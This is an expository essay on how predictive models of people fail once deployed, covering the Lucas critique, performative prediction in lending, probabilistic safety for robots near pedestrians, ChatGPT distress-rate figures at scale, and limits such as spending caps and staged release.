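Even an accurate model of people can stop being accurate because someone uses it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this objection to the way governments used economic models. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from the present one:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state, $x_t$ includes policy, $e_t$ is random shocks and $\theta$ is a set of parameters fitted to past data. To compare policies, economists varied $x_t$ and left $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change $\theta$ itself.

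One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. In a simplified version, people spend 90 cents of every dollar of lasting income and almost nothing from a one-off payment. If 80% of past variation in income was lasting, people spent an average of 72 cents of each extra dollar. A government that uses this average to predict the effect of a one-off payment will greatly overestimate how much people spend.

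Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. But accurate forecasts under an existing policy are no evidence that the models can predict the effects of a new one, because they don't test whether $\theta$ stays the same when the policy changes. Lucas also noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and kept refitting their equations. If $\theta$ had been fixed, the older data would have made their estimates more precise.

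Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same problem in machine learning. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the population that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. In their main example, a bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest enough to add half a point to their real risk. The bank fits a model to past data, predicts 10%, raises the rate, and 15% default. It retrains the model, predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches

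$$\frac{10\%}{1-0.5} = 20\% .$$

The past data justified a bound of 10% on the default rate, but the bound was false from the first day of the policy. When the model predicts a 20% risk, its predictions are correct, but twice as many borrowers default as before. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the actual default rate, retraining would never settle, and almost everyone would default after four rounds.

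Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the loss function, repeated retraining converges if a small change in the model can shift the population only slightly. They also show that the resulting model need not be the best one available. They assume that the same model always produces the same population, which may not hold for borrowers who remember how the bank previously treated them.

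The opposite effect can also occur. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes borrowers who look risky but could repay if a different model offered them cheaper loans. A bank that has always charged them high rates has no data showing this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such effects as distribution shift that deployment causes. The bounds for distribution shift still apply, but the designer would have to know the size of the shift before deploying the model.

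### Robots that have to avoid people

A robot that must stay safe whatever a nearby person does may have no safe way to move. Fisac and colleagues worked with a small drone that flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in a square room 3.66 metres wide, where a person walks at about 1 metre per second. The drone must not be directly above or beside the person, whatever its height. Someone who starts in the middle of the room can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, so a drone that must avoid every place the person could be has nowhere to fly after that. A person who chased the drone would always catch it, so the only way to guarantee safety in the worst case is to keep the drone out of the room.

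Fisac and colleagues therefore used a worst-case bound only for the drone's deviations from its planned path, and a probability for the person's movements. The drone rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1%. To test this method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In some of the walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model. A drone with permanently high confidence in its model kept its course and came dangerously close to them. A drone that re-estimated $\beta$ flew more cautiously when people left the predicted path. It almost always kept a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than drones whose confidence was permanently high or low.

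The 1% can understate the risk of a collision because, to save time, the drone uses the risk at the most dangerous single moment as its estimate for the whole path. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the risk of a collision somewhere on the path could be anything from 1% to 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as it gets new information. They also assume that the person does not react to the drone, which is always true of people in a recording.

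*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise between probabilistic and worst-case prediction. The method discards actions to which its model assigns very low probability and treats all the others as equally possible. In one example, the robot's model assumed that a person would walk to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. A standard probabilistic predictor gave too little weight to this middle path, and the robot collided with the person in simulation. Enclosing every place the person could reach would have been safe but would have blocked the robot's way. The new method kept the middle path in the prediction, and the robot avoided the person both in simulation and in a test with a real participant.

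The method's guarantee covers people whose every step has a high enough probability under the model. It may not cover someone who suddenly turns back to pick up a dropped phone. The robot also needs time to learn how a person is moving. In one example, it initially assigned a 90% probability to a person walking at random, and it took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a high probability to them walking straight ahead. The person could walk up to 11 metres in that time.

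Recent work uses observed errors to calibrate predictions, as conformal prediction does for glucose forecasts. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies this approach to robots in crowds and notes that the assumptions behind robust reachable sets are hard to satisfy there, because prediction errors change with the surrounding scene. Calibration also doesn't determine what the robot should do when the calibrated region leaves it no room to move.

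Walking is one of the easiest human responses to bound, because people have a top speed and a sensor can measure their position many times a second. Responses to advice are harder to bound. The same sentence may have no effect on one reader and lead another to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, so a worst-case set of responses would have to include almost anything a person can do.

### Small shares of a very large population

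Fitted probabilities run into a different problem when a system has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, gives the number of weekly users at the time as 800 million, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the figures out:

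| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are rates of distress among users, not of harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and the figures do not show whether the conversations helped or harmed them. The groups also overlap, and OpenAI expects the estimates to change as its methods improve.

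The figures do show that a small share of users can be a large number of people. A failure probability of one in 10,000 per user per week would be impressive for a medical device, but among 800 million users it would mean an average of 80,000 failures a week. Keeping the expected number below one a week requires a probability below one in 800 million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require all 800 million people to use the system for three weeks without a failure.

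Counting failures is also difficult. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 8.5 million people a week, but only about 550,000 of them would show such signs. Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the model's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, whereas anyone reading a glucose meter can see whether the number is below 70 mg/dL.

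OpenAI estimates that an update reduced the share of responses that fall short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of the new model's responses met the standard, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 people would not give the number of failures.

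### Limiting actions when responses are unpredictable

Even if nobody can predict how people will respond, a designer can still limit what the system does to them. For example, if an AI agent can transfer at most $100 a day from its owner's account, even a clever fraudster cannot make it lose more than that each day. This worst-case guarantee needs no model of human behaviour, because the limit applies to money, one of the few conserved quantities in social life. Restricting a medical device to low-risk patients and procedures is a similar precaution.

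Such limits also block useful actions. An agent that can spend only $100 a day cannot pay the rent, just as a cautious insulin controller cannot give enough insulin to cover a meal. A limit per person also doesn't limit the total loss. If a million people use the same agent and one trick works on all of them, the loss can reach $100 million a day.

A second precaution is to prefer actions that people can undo. For example, a bank can hold a large transfer for a day before releasing it, which helps only if someone notices a mistake within that day. Reversibility also makes trials harder to interpret, for the reason Lucas gave. People may save a payment they believe is temporary and spend one they believe is permanent, so a trial of a reversible policy may not show how they would respond to a permanent one.

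Developers can also widen access in stages, as drug trials do. If $n$ users have had no failure, the failure probability is at most about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Expanding to ten times as many users then leads to at most about 30 expected failures, whatever $n$ is. Starting from 300 people, seven such steps would reach 800 million. Doubling the number each time limits the expected failures to about six per step but takes 22 steps. The calculation assumes that new users resemble the old ones and that failures appear before the next step. A one-week stage may be long enough to catch fraud, but not a dependence that develops over months.

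Small stages can also reveal how strongly people react. In the loan example, the bank could raise interest for a few hundred randomly chosen borrowers and compare their defaults with those of similar borrowers at the old rate. Before retraining its model on everyone, the bank would then see that higher interest causes defaults. For the chatbot figures, a random comparison can separate distress that a new feature causes from distress that users already had.

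The argument that such measures suffice is that medicine already relies on them. For example, the study that the FDA wanted for SEDASYS would have counted rescues without modelling how patients or nurses behave. The same approach seems sufficient for an AI agent with a spending limit, whose mistakes are visible within days and can be repaired with money.

The case for staged release is much less convincing where a response depends on how many other people use the system. A navigation app that sends 1% of drivers down a side street saves them time, but giving the same advice to half of all drivers blocks the street, which a small trial would not show. Attackers may also ignore a system with 300 users and study it closely once it has 300 million. And if one failure could be catastrophic, a staged release only changes when it happens.

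The effects of advice are the hardest to bound. A developer can limit how much money an agent spends, but limiting how many words it writes does little to limit what readers do in response. To block only harmful advice, a filter has to judge how a particular reader will respond, which requires the model of human behaviour that the limit was meant to make unnecessary. Staged release and monitoring can reduce the harm, but they cannot guarantee a bound on it for the next hundred million users.
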